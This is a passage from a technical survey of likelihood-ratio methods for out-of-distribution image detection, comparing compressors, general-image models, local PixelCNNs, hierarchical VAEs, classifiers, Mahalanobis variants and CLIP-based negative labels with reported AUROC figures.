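The cheapest comparison model is a program that most computers already have. A lossless compressor such as PNG needs fewer bits for an image with predictable pixels, so file length can serve as a log-probability. A file of L(x) bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L(x)), and the score in bits is

LLR(x) = log₂ p_in(x) + L(x).

Serrà and colleagues propose this in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, but they use the opposite sign and divide by the number of pixel values. They assume that a compressor captures smoothness and repetition but has no bias towards any particular kind of content.

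Their evidence is that complexity accounts for most of the variation in likelihood. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between compressed length and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. It was weaker, around −0.77, for models trained on Fashion-MNIST.

They also ran an experiment on images of uniform random noise. They averaged the pixels in blocks, from 2 × 2 up to 32 × 32, doubling the block width each time, and enlarged each result back to full size. The log-likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step, from pure noise to a constant colour. Since only the pooling factor changed, they conclude that complexity plays a major role, but pooling also reduces contrast. Averaging k × k independent values divides their standard deviation by k, so it falls from about 74 intensity levels to about 2 by the last step, when every image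 is close to mid-grey. Nalisnick and colleagues' variance account also predicts a rise in likelihood here, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The method needs no second round of training, and its only setting is the choice of compressor, which greatly affects detection. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC against MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

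The published figures are also too favourable. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) report that Serrà and colleagues confirmed in writing that the AUROCs compare ID training images with OOD test images. A generative model usually fits its training images better than new ones, so this comparison makes detection easier. The effect appears in a control in the original paper, where the Glow and FLIF score separated CIFAR-10 training images from CIFAR-10 test images with an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5.

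When Schirrmeister and colleagues reimplemented the score with PNG and used test images throughout, Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 reached AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.823 against SVHN. The correction made detection worse where plain likelihood already worked, lowering the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.983 to 0.744 for a Glow trained on SVHN.

Code lengths measured by Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* help to explain this. Their PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.12 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.13 for SVHN, while FLIF needed 4.19 and 2.93. The average LLR is therefore 1.07 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 0.80 for SVHN, which is the right order. But both averages are well above zero, because the PixelCNN compresses both datasets better than FLIF does. One of the decision rules that Serrà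 and colleagues suggest, which flags an input when the compressor's code is shorter than the model's, would therefore accept the average SVHN image. PNG needed 5.87 and 5.68 bits per dimension, which reverses the order, with an average LLR of 2.75 for CIFAR-10 and 3.55 for SVHN. PNG file sizes depend on the encoder's settings, which may be why other groups got above-chance results with it.

### A model of general images

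Schirrmeister and colleagues replace the compressor with a neural network trained on a broad collection of photographs:

LLR(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_general(x).

They assume that the ID data are a specialised part of a larger population, and that both networks learn the low-level regularities of that population equally well. Their evidence for shared regularities is strong. Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and general photographs ranked images by likelihood almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of networks. In another test, they combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image (how strong each spatial frequency is) with the phases of a second (where the waves line up). The result looks like the second image, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the first image and less than 0.05 with that of the second.

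The general model, trained on a million images from 80 Million Tiny Images, reached 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The in-distribution model started from the general model's weights, continued training on CIFAR-10, and reached 3.36. Its advantage on its own data was therefore about 0.05 bits per dimension, or 150 bits per image out of roughly 10,000. That difference was enough to raise the AUROC against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939.

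A general model takes days to train on one graphics card, but it can serve any number of in-distribution models from the same domain. The difficulty is finding suitable data. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was in-distribution and three other types were out-of-distribution. Plain likelihood scored 0.533, the ratio against a model of general photographs scored 0.683, and the ratio against a model of brain scans scored 0.783. The last figure is weaker evidence of how well the method detects unknown inputs, because the brain-scan model had trained on all four types, including the three out-of-distribution ones.

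The general images can also help to train the in-distribution model. For each general image x_g, Schirrmeister and colleagues add the penalty

−λ · log σ( [log p_general(x_g) − log p_in(x_g)] / T ),

where σ is the logistic function, λ = 6,000 and T = 1,000. This is the usual loss for a binary classifier, with the scaled log-ratio as its logit. It is large when the in-distribution model gives a general image too much probability. Log-ratios can run to hundreds or thousands, so without a large T the logistic function would saturate and training would get almost no signal from most images. With this outlier loss, the ratio's AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.939 to 0.986. Plain likelihood rose from 0.088 to 0.955, so most of the correction had moved into the in-distribution model itself.

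For users without general data, the same paper offers a score from a single Glow network. Glow processes an image at three scales. It sets aside part of its output after each of the first two and passes the rest on, and the log-likelihood is the sum of one contribution per scale:

log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x).

The score is c₃ alone, which equals log p(x) minus the two low-level contributions, so it has the form of a ratio without a second model. When the final-scale outputs of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image were swapped and the network was run backwards, the class of the resulting picture matched the image that supplied the final-scale output. The score reached 0.929 on SVHN. It depends on the network putting object-level information in its last scale, and on the OOD inputs differing there.

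### Why the two networks should match

Schirrmeister and colleagues tried both Glow and PixelCNN++ in each role. These are the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

| In-distribution model | Divided by a general Glow | Divided by a general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.948 | 0.944 |

The bad combination splits into two parts:

log p_in,Glow − log p_gen,Pixel = [log p_in,Glow − log p_gen,Glow] + [log p_gen,Glow − log p_gen,Pixel].

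The first bracket is the matched score, which works. The second compares two architectures trained on the same general data and does not measure whether the image belongs to CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ is the better density model, and its advantage over Glow is much larger on CIFAR images than on SVHN images. The second bracket therefore lowers the scores of CIFAR images more than those of SVHN images, by enough to reverse the ranking.

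With PixelCNN++ in the numerator and Glow in the denominator, the second bracket changes sign and the same quirk favours CIFAR-10. The 0.948 is therefore partly luck, and a user who doesn't know the OOD data can't tell whether the mismatch will help or hurt. Averaged over nine pairs of datasets, Glow divided by PixelCNN++ scored 0.532, worse than the 0.613 of Glow's likelihood alone. The two matched combinations scored 0.857 and 0.870. Using a compressor as the comparison model is an extreme mismatch, and the authors say this is why PNG made the SVHN model's results worse.

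Starting both networks from the same weights also helps. For CIFAR-100, a network that began as a copy of the general model was about 6% better at detection than one trained for the extra time on CIFAR-100 itself, probably because networks with a common origin make similar errors, which cancel in the ratio. For the same reason, a pretrained language model is a convenient denominator for its own fine-tuned versions.

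### A model of small neighbourhoods

Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoid the need for extra data by limiting the comparison model's field of view. Both networks train on the uncorrupted ID images. The full model is an ordinary PixelCNN. The local model predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels within a horizon h:

p_local(x) = Π_ij p(x_ij | earlier pixels at most h rows and h columns away).

With h = 3, the context is 24 pixels, made up of three rows of seven above the pixel being predicted and three pixels to its left. The network's first layer uses a 7 × 7 window and all later layers use 1 × 1 windows, so adding layers does not enlarge the context. Samples from the network have consistent texture but show no recognisable objects.

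The authors assume that the full model is a product of a local part and a non-local part,

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing by the local model leaves the non-local part, up to that constant. They tested the idea by measuring how many bits per dimension each model needs. The last column below multiplies the difference by the number of pixel values per image.

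| Training data | Test images | Full model | Local model | Average LLR per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | about +86 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | about −8 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.48 | 2.44 | about −31 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | about +400 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | about 0 |
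| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 3.33 | 3.35 | about +60 bits |

On the training distribution, the full model does better than one that sees only a patch of texture, but on other data its wider view helps barely or not at all. This is probably the most direct evidence that local features dominate the likelihood of unfamiliar images. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.969. The authors left out pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because they considered the classes to overlap, so the result covers only fairly distant data.

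The horizon h needs tuning. If it is too wide, the local model turns into the full model and the score becomes a constant. The gap in average LLR between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST already shrinks from 0.17 bits per pixel at h = 2 to 0.12 at h = 3 and 0.09 at h = 5. However, a bigger average gap does not necessarily give a better AUROC, because a very narrow model leaves more ordinary texture uncancelled, which makes individual scores noisier.

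The method should also be weak when an OOD input differs only in fine texture, such as sensor noise. Both models would predict it badly, and most of the difference would cancel in the ratio. This is an advantage for a user who wants to detect new classes and ignore new cameras.

### The upper layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE generates an image from several layers of hidden variables, z₁ to z_L. The top layer, z_L, tends to determine overall content, and the bottom layer, z₁, fine detail. The model approximates log p(x) with a lower bound ℒ(x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO), computed using hidden variables inferred from the input.

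Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, compare this bound with a second one from the same network. The second bound, ℒ^(>k), infers only the layers above k from the input. For the k lowest layers, the network draws values from its own expectations given the layers above. In effect, it has to rebuild the image from a description of its content. With high meaning in-distribution, the score is

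LLR(x) = ℒ^(>k)(x) − ℒ(x).

Havtorn and colleagues use the opposite sign for the ratio. They use the ordinary likelihood bound as the comparison model because low-level detail dominates it, and a network trained on images of clothes can use that detail to reconstruct digits almost perfectly. When both bounds are written exactly, log p(x) appears in each and cancels, so the score depends only on how closely each bound's distribution over the latent variables matches the true posterior for the image.

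For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary likelihood bound gave 0.420 bits per dimension for clothes and 0.317 for MNIST digits, the familiar reversal in which unfamiliar images score as more likely. When the lowest layer was sampled from the network's prior instead of inferred from the image, the figures rose to 0.476 for clothes and 0.601 for digits. The increase was 0.056 for clothes and 0.284 for digits, so it separates the two sets in the right order. The best AUROC was 0.986.

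The method needs only one network trained on one dataset, with no corrupted copies or outside images. The large version for colour photographs took about a week to train on a single graphics card, and scoring requires several passes per image. That version scored 0.891 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The noise-based ratio of Ren and colleagues performs poorly with VAEs. Havtorn and colleagues cite a retest in which it scored 0.265 on the same pair, compared with 0.930 with PixelCNN++.

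The method's weak point is the choice of k. In the large colour model, k = 1 adds 5.3 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images and only 4.3 for SVHN images, so SVHN wrongly appears more familiar on average. With k = 2 the increases are 16.2 and 22.8, which correctly ranks SVHN as less familiar. For each OOD dataset, Havtorn and colleagues reported the k with the highest AUROC on that dataset, but a deployed system doesn't have the information to choose k this way. They suggest computing the score for every k in practice and flagging an input if any value is unusual. The threshold then has to account for the extra chances of a false alarm from checking several scores.

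They also warn that the score would probably fail when the difference lies in low-level statistics. A network trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.992 using the ordinary bound, but 0.939 using the ratio. The score may also misjudge rare but legitimate inputs. When a related network rebuilt a portrait from its upper layers, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

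### A classifier in place of two generative models

If only the ratio matters, there is no need to learn either density. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, train a binary classifier to distinguish ID images from comparison images. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's log-odds again estimate the ratio:

LLR(x) = log [ P(ID | x) / (1 − P(ID | x)) ].

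Choosing a comparison model here means choosing comparison data. One version uses 300,000 general photographs. The other crops the ID images at random and enlarges the crops to full size, which is meant to preserve local features and destroy the overall composition. Both versions also include the ID images in the comparison set, so that it covers the whole range of inputs. Including them should not change the ranking. If r is the ratio against the other images and a share w of the comparison set is ID, the classifier learns r/(wr + 1 − w), which still rises with r but can't exceed 1/w.

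A classifier can also reach near-perfect accuracy from one trivial cue that separates the two sets, and so learn little about the ratio elsewhere. Researchers call this the density-chasm problem. Adding noise only to the comparison images would create such a cue, so Zhang and colleagues add the same Gaussian noise to both sets. This raised the AUROC and made it much steadier over 1,000 rounds of training.

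| CIFAR-10 against | Cropped ID images | General photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.583 | 0.965 |

The authors suspect that the crops don't represent the full range of images with valid local features. Blur may be part of the explanation. Enlarging a crop blurs it, so the classifier can learn to treat blurry images as OOD and sharp ones as ID. That rule would correctly classify house numbers as OOD because they are smooth, but it would mistake large scenes shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels for ID because they are sharp.

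Ren and colleagues' classifier, trained to distinguish clean images from corrupted ones, scored 0.508 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In the table, the same basic method scores 0.982 with general photographs, so the comparison data probably caused most of the earlier failure. Zhang and Wischik suggest that real auxiliary images work better than altered ID images because the real ones resemble the OOD test sets more closely or overlap with them. If so, part of the advantage could disappear on inputs that no general collection covers. How well a proxy generalizes to unseen kinds of OOD data was an open question when they wrote, and the benchmarks here are not enough to resolve it.

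Researchers still use this approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies it to each pixel's feature vector to find unfamiliar regions in an image, using stand-in outliers to represent OOD data.

### Diffusion models and recent alternatives

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Their likelihood bound is a sum of terms, one for each noise level. The terms for low noise levels concern fine detail, and image complexity affects them most. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) divides the low-noise part of the bound by the total and calls the result the Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio. Like the score from a hierarchical VAE, this ratio compares two quantities from one model and needs no outside data. It has a similar weakness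 in principle, because someone has to decide which noise levels count as low.

*One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) estimates the log-ratio directly in a single pass through a network. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, it reports an AUROC of 0.92 on far-OOD data and 0.86 on near-OOD data.

Other recent work drops the explicit denominator. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that the trouble comes from working in pixel space, not from likelihood itself. They run images through a pretrained encoder, which turns each image into a vector of features, and fit a diffusion model to the vectors. Plain likelihood in that space performed on par with the best existing methods. In Zhang and Wischik's terms, the method still has a denominator, which is now a constant over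 features instead of pixels. This assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly, which may be much more reasonable in feature space because the encoder has already discarded most of the texture. Detection then depends on the choice of encoder, as it did before on the choice of comparison model, and the detector can't find differences that the encoder ignores.

### Which one to use

Apart from the weaker compressors, these methods mostly have published AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.98 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Small differences in this range mean little because the groups used different networks and training budgets, and sometimes chose settings using OOD data. The available data and the likely failures are a better basis for choosing a comparison model. When a broad, unlabelled collection from the right domain exists, the binary classifier is a sensible first attempt, since it doesn't require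 training a generative model and its AUROC of 0.982 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is close to the best. Without such a collection, the neighbourhood model makes the fewest assumptions about what OOD inputs look like.

| Comparison model | What it needs | Main risk | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | A second network; a noise rate to tune | Results vary with tuning and architecture | The data have a plain background that noise leaves learnable |
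| Lossless compressor | A compressor suited to the data type | Results vary by compressor; can harm a detector that already works | A quick baseline, or no budget for a second network |
| General images | A broad dataset; a second network of the same architecture | The dataset doesn't represent the domain | Many in-distribution models can share one general model |
| Small neighbourhoods | A second, smaller network; a horizon to choose | Misses differences in fine texture | No outside data, and new classes matter more than new sensors |
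| Bounds within a hierarchical VAE | One large network; a number of layers to choose | The wrong layer reverses the ranking | A hierarchical VAE is already in use |
| Binary classifier | A broad dataset; no generative model | Learns a trivial cue, such as blur | Good comparison data exist and scoring must be fast |
| Noise levels within a diffusion model | One diffusion model; a cut-off for low noise | The cut-off suits some OOD data and not others | A diffusion model of the ID data already exists |

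## Using likelihood ratios with a classifier

Most systems that need a detector already contain a classifier, and its class softmax is a likelihood ratio of a kind. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives

p(k | x) / p(k) = p(x | k) / p(x).

The softmax probability of class k divided by that class's share of the training data equals the density of the input under class k divided by its density under the mixture of all the known classes. With ten equally likely classes, this ratio cannot exceed 10, and a softmax probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, which means the input's density is nine times as high under that class as under the mixture.

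Suppose the input is an image of a house number, and all ten class densities are a million times lower there than at an ordinary photograph with a softmax score of 0.9. The mixture density is also a million times lower, so the ratio is still 9 and the softmax score is still 0.9. This is why the cat-dog classifier mentioned earlier could confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog.

The denominator is the ID distribution itself, which is a problem because detection needs a denominator that stays comparatively high when all the class densities fall together. Several methods supply one, but not all of them are strictly likelihood ratios, which require two probability densities for the same variable. Some are called likelihood ratios but only subtract one score from another.

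### What class probabilities leave out

Part of the missing information is in the softmax formula. Let a_k be the logit for class k. If exp(a_k) were proportional to p(x | k), with the same constant for every class and input, the sum Σ_j exp(a_j) would be proportional to p(x). Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The class probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the sum can take any value without changing them.

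*Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scales every feature vector z to length one, which puts it on a sphere. It models each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on a sphere, with the same spread for all classes. Under this model, the logarithm of the softmax denominator equals log p(z) plus a constant. This holds only if the features follow these distributions, which training on labels does not guarantee. The score is also a plain likelihood, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio whose OOD distribution is uniform over the sphere.

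Many practitioners skip the constraints and apply the same log-sum to an ordinary classifier, calling it the energy score. In Burapacheep and Li's comparison on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the overall size of the logits in this way helped only on far-OOD data. The energy score averaged an AUROC of 0.899 on three far-OOD datasets, against 0.853 for the maximum class probability. On NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, the energy score reached 0.797 and the maximum class probability 0.800.

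Another common score is the entropy of the class probabilities, H(x) = −Σ_k p(k | x) log p(k | x). With ten classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 10 = 2.30, when all classes are equally likely. Zhang and Wischik point out that flagging inputs with high entropy amounts to a likelihood-ratio test with

p_out(x) ∝ exp(H(x)) · p_in(x).

They know of no work on what this distribution looks like, but the formula gives a fair idea. Since exp(H) lies between 1 and 10, the implied OOD density is the ID density with up to ten times the weight on ambiguous inputs. If p_in rarely produces house numbers, this distribution would rarely produce them either. The entropy score is therefore ideal for detecting ambiguous inputs, such as photographs that might show either a cat or a dog.

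This reading is not evidence in favour of entropy, because almost any score s can be turned into a ratio in the same way, by defining p_out as proportional to exp(−s) · p_in. It is useful mainly for showing the assumption about p_out behind a score. Confidence scores work to some extent, as the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN showed, but their success depends on how trained networks happen to behave on unfamiliar images. Bayes' theorem does not imply that the networks will be unsure about those images.

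### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns each input into a feature vector z, from which the last layer computes the logits. The Mahalanobis score, one of the baselines in the earlier image experiments, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class k, with a separate mean μ_k but one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The squared distance to class k, in units of the typical spread, is

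MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

and an input far from every class counts as OOD. This is a class density without a denominator. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, added one, taking the idea from the earlier ratio with a background model. They fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, to all the training features regardless of class.

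The log-density of a D-dimensional Gaussian is −½MD − ½ log|Σ| − (D/2) log 2π, where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Subtracting the all-data Gaussian from the Gaussian of class k gives

log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = ½ [MD_0(z) − MD_k(z)] + ½ log( |Σ_0| / |Σ| ).

The last term is the same for every input and every class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The relative Mahalanobis score is the largest value of MD_0(z) − MD_k(z) over all classes k. It needs no retraining, no OOD data and no hyperparameters.

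This denominator and the one in the class softmax both describe the training data. The softmax compares a class with a mixture of narrow class distributions, which is close to zero wherever all of them are. The single Gaussian also covers the gaps between classes, so it can exceed every class density there. For any one class, the score is a likelihood ratio in the strict sense, though for features instead of images. Taking the best class makes it a generalised likelihood ratio, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not guarantee to be optimal even if both fits are perfect.

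The paper shows the effect of the subtraction with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. In the first dimension, two ID classes have means of −1 and +1, and the OOD data have means of −3 and +3. The other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for all the data, and every dimension has a standard deviation of 0.25. A perfect classifier would give odds of e^96 in favour of the +1 class for a point at +3, compared with e^32 for a point at the centre of that class, so it would be more confident about the OOD point.

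Mahalanobis distance reflects the difference, because the point at 3 has a squared distance of 64 in the first dimension. However, each of the other 1,023 dimensions adds a random amount averaging 1, and their total has a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs. With this much noise in the scores of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, a gap of 64 implies an AUROC of about 0.83, and Ren and colleagues measured 0.831. The class Gaussians and the all-data Gaussian are the same in those 1,023 dimensions, so the noise cancels in the relative score and the AUROC rises to 1.

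The paper explains that OOD points get a log-ratio near zero because neither Gaussian fits them. But its own numbers give a log-ratio of about −26 at 3, where the squared distance is 64 from the class and only about 8.5 from the broad Gaussian.

Real features show a similar pattern. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the team split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions along which the features vary independently. CIFAR-10 images were clearly further away than CIFAR-100 images only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The other directions added similar amounts to the distance for both datasets, which obscured much of the difference. Keeping only the top directions also helped, with a best AUROC of 0.797 at 76 directions, but finding that number required OOD data. The relative score reached 0.811 without having to choose a number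 of directions.

The near-OOD results depend heavily on the features. In this table, ViT is an image network and BERT is a network for text or DNA. Both were pretrained on large amounts of data, and fine-tuning continues that training on the ID classes.

| ID against OOD data | Features | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
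| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ViT, not fine-tuned | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Known against new bacteria | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Known against new bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Known against new user requests | BERT, not fine-tuned | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
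| Known against new user requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

The subtraction helps most when the features contain a lot of information unrelated to the classes, as in networks without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the advantage over plain Mahalanobis distance mostly disappears, except on the bacteria data. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may remove the features that carry no class information, which would leave little for the subtraction to cancel. In this table, the relative score never beats the maximum class probability by more than 0.025. Better features raise the CIFAR-100 result by 0.12, far more than the denominator does.

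The relative score is also more stable during training. When a network learned to classify bacteria, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance peaked at 0.662 early on and then fell to 0.531, while test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. Someone without OOD data would not know to stop training early. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

A later comparison by another group suggests that the denominator still matters for some fine-tuned networks. Jung, Dipnall and colleagues (2024), in *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score*, tested a fine-tuned ViT on 13 datasets. Eleven of the tests split a dataset's classes into half ID and half OOD, and the other two paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The relative score averaged 0.861 and the plain score 0.840. The relative score did better on only seven of the 13, but by 0.07 or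 more on aircraft models, pet breeds and satellite images. Aircraft and pet classes look much alike, so the ratio can cancel a lot of shared appearance. The relative score did worse on both CIFAR tests, as in the original paper.

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the all-data Gaussian a more specific meaning. They start from a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always reserves some probability for a class absent from the data. If every known class has N examples, then

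P(known class | x) = σ( log Σ_k exp(λ_k) − log(α/N) ),

where σ is the logistic function and λ_k is the log-ratio between the density of class k and the density expected of a new class. The parameter α sets how readily the model expects new classes, so it acts as the threshold. With many examples per class, and class means spread widely compared with the variation inside classes, the log-sum comes within roughly log K of half the relative Mahalanobis score, apart from a constant, where K is the number of classes.

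In this interpretation, the denominator is a forecast of where new classes will appear, based on the assumption that their means come from the same Gaussian population as the means of the known classes. This assumption is reasonable for a new breed of dog, but much less obviously so for images of house numbers. Linderman and colleagues also found that the shared covariance matrix is unrealistic for ImageNet features, because classes differ in spread by more than chance would explain. They propose models that estimate a separate matrix for each class while pooling information between classes, and report gains especially when classes differ in spread and have few examples.

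### Adding outside labels to the softmax

CLIP is a pair of networks trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. One network turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for a text, and the cosine similarity of the vectors measures how well the image and text match. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with short texts containing the class names and applies a softmax to the similarities. A new class can be added by supplying its name, without any training images.

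Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this to put outside classes into the softmax. They add the names of OOD classes to the list and score an image by the total probability of the ID names. Let s(x, y) be the similarity between image x and label y, and let τ be a temperature, a constant that controls how sharply the softmax favours the best match. Write

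A = Σ_ID exp(s(x, y)/τ) and B = Σ_outside exp(s(x, y)/τ).

The probability on the outside labels is then

B / (A + B) = 1 / (1 + exp(log A − log B)),

which is a logistic function of log B − log A. It has the same form as the earlier formula for P(OOD | x), with log A − log B standing in for the LLR plus the prior log-odds. Without outside labels B is zero and the total ID probability is 1 for every image, which is the original problem with the class softmax.

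The difference log A − log B would be a log-likelihood ratio, up to a constant, if exp(s/τ) were proportional to p(x | y) / p(x), because p(x) appears in both sums and cancels. An ideal model trained with CLIP's matching objective would satisfy this condition. The score is best regarded as a rough approximation to a log-likelihood ratio between two mixtures of labels, because a real model has to express p(x | y) / p(x) through the angle between two vectors, and class names are not a random sample of captions.

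| AUROC with CLIP | ID names only | With outside names |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.931 | 0.997 |

The outside names in the first two rows were the class names of the OOD test set, which for SVHN was just the word "number". These results therefore show how well the score works when someone has guessed the unknown classes correctly. The two 0.947s are identical because swapping the ID and OOD datasets only reverses the score. Fort and colleagues also tried images in place of names. With a fine-tuned ViT, one labelled image per outside class raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.962 to 0.987. Fort and colleagues scored about 0.96 when they attempted the task themselves.

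Later methods try to do without this foreknowledge. NegLabel searches the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and keeps the 15% least similar to the ID labels. The sum B then runs over these negative labels. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows how such labels can cause errors. A photograph of a beach had similarities of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.261 to "sandbar", both ID labels, but 0.315 to "costa rica" and 0.306 to "tobago", both negative labels. With the usual temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.04 between "costa rica" and "beach" becomes a factor of e^4, or about 55. On these four labels alone, the ID share is only 0.016, so the detector rejects the photograph.

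NegRefine uses a language model to find and delete negative labels that are proper nouns or subcategories of ID labels, such as "african daisy" when "daisy" is a class. To handle images that contain both a known and an unknown object, it also raises the score when adding an ID label to a negative label improves the match. For example, an image of a bee on a flower matched "bee" at 0.302 and the negative label "tickseed sunflower" at 0.319, but matched "bee and tickseed sunflower" at 0.344. This practical correction has no counterpart in a likelihood ratio.

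With ImageNet as the ID data, the results were as follows. The first row uses ID labels alone.

| AUROC | iNaturalist (nature photographs) | OpenImage-O | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.946 | 0.920 | 0.743 |
| NegLabel | 0.995 | 0.937 | 0.773 |
| NegRefine | 0.996 | 0.950 | 0.819 |

At a threshold that admits 95% of ID images, NegRefine also accepts as ID 1.5% of the iNaturalist images and 62% of the NINCO images. This is probably partly because NegLabel keeps the words least like the ID labels, so a new class that resembles a known one may have no matching word in the denominator. The same mismatch occurs in the Gaussian examples.

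*COOkeD* (2025) reports a wide gap in detection performance between near- and far-OOD data for every CLIP baseline. When the ID classes were textures, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on near-OOD data. On textures and aerial images, which CLIP classifies less reliably, NegLabel often did worse than matching against the ID labels alone. Adding a classifier trained on the ID data narrowed the gap. Jung and colleagues also found that NegLabel did worse on textures, scoring 0.613 compared with 0.647 for ID labels alone. NegLabel averaged 0.785 over all 13 of their near-OOD tests and 0.942 on four far-OOD datasets.

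Their own method uses a denominator that doesn't involve guessing words. Some users of CLIP replace the phrase "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few training images per class. Jung and colleagues compare the image with these vectors alone, without a class name, which measures how far it resembles the ID data in general. The score is

max_k s(x, phrase with class k) − β · s(x, phrase without a class).

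They choose β so that the score is uncorrelated with the second term on the ID training images. The best value in one example was 2.2, whereas a log-likelihood ratio would weight the two terms equally. They describe the ratio as a conceptual motivation, not an exact model. With 16 training images per class, the score averaged 0.871 on the near-OOD tests, against 0.851 for the first term alone, so the second term added about 0.02. Most of the lead over NegLabel, which uses no training images, must come from elsewhere.

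In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) move away from negative labels, objecting that such methods depend on the quality of the proxy words and on settings that may not transfer to other datasets. They keep the original CLIP alongside a version adapted to the ID data, and add up the four similarities between the two image vectors and the two text vectors. An unfamiliar image that fools the adapted version must then also match the original one. They report better results than strong CLIP baselines on far, near and deliberately hard OOD data. The score has no denominator for OOD data, and it adds the two networks' similarities where a log-ratio would subtract one from the other.

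### Unknown objects in road scenes

A segmentation network for driving labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian or another known class, even the pixels of a crate on the road. A detector therefore has to score each pixel, and its comparison data must also consist of pixels. Researchers usually make these data by cutting an object out of an image in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasting it at a random position in a street scene from Cityscapes, the ID training set. They choose objects whose class does not occur in the driving data. The pasted pixels count as OOD and the others as ID.

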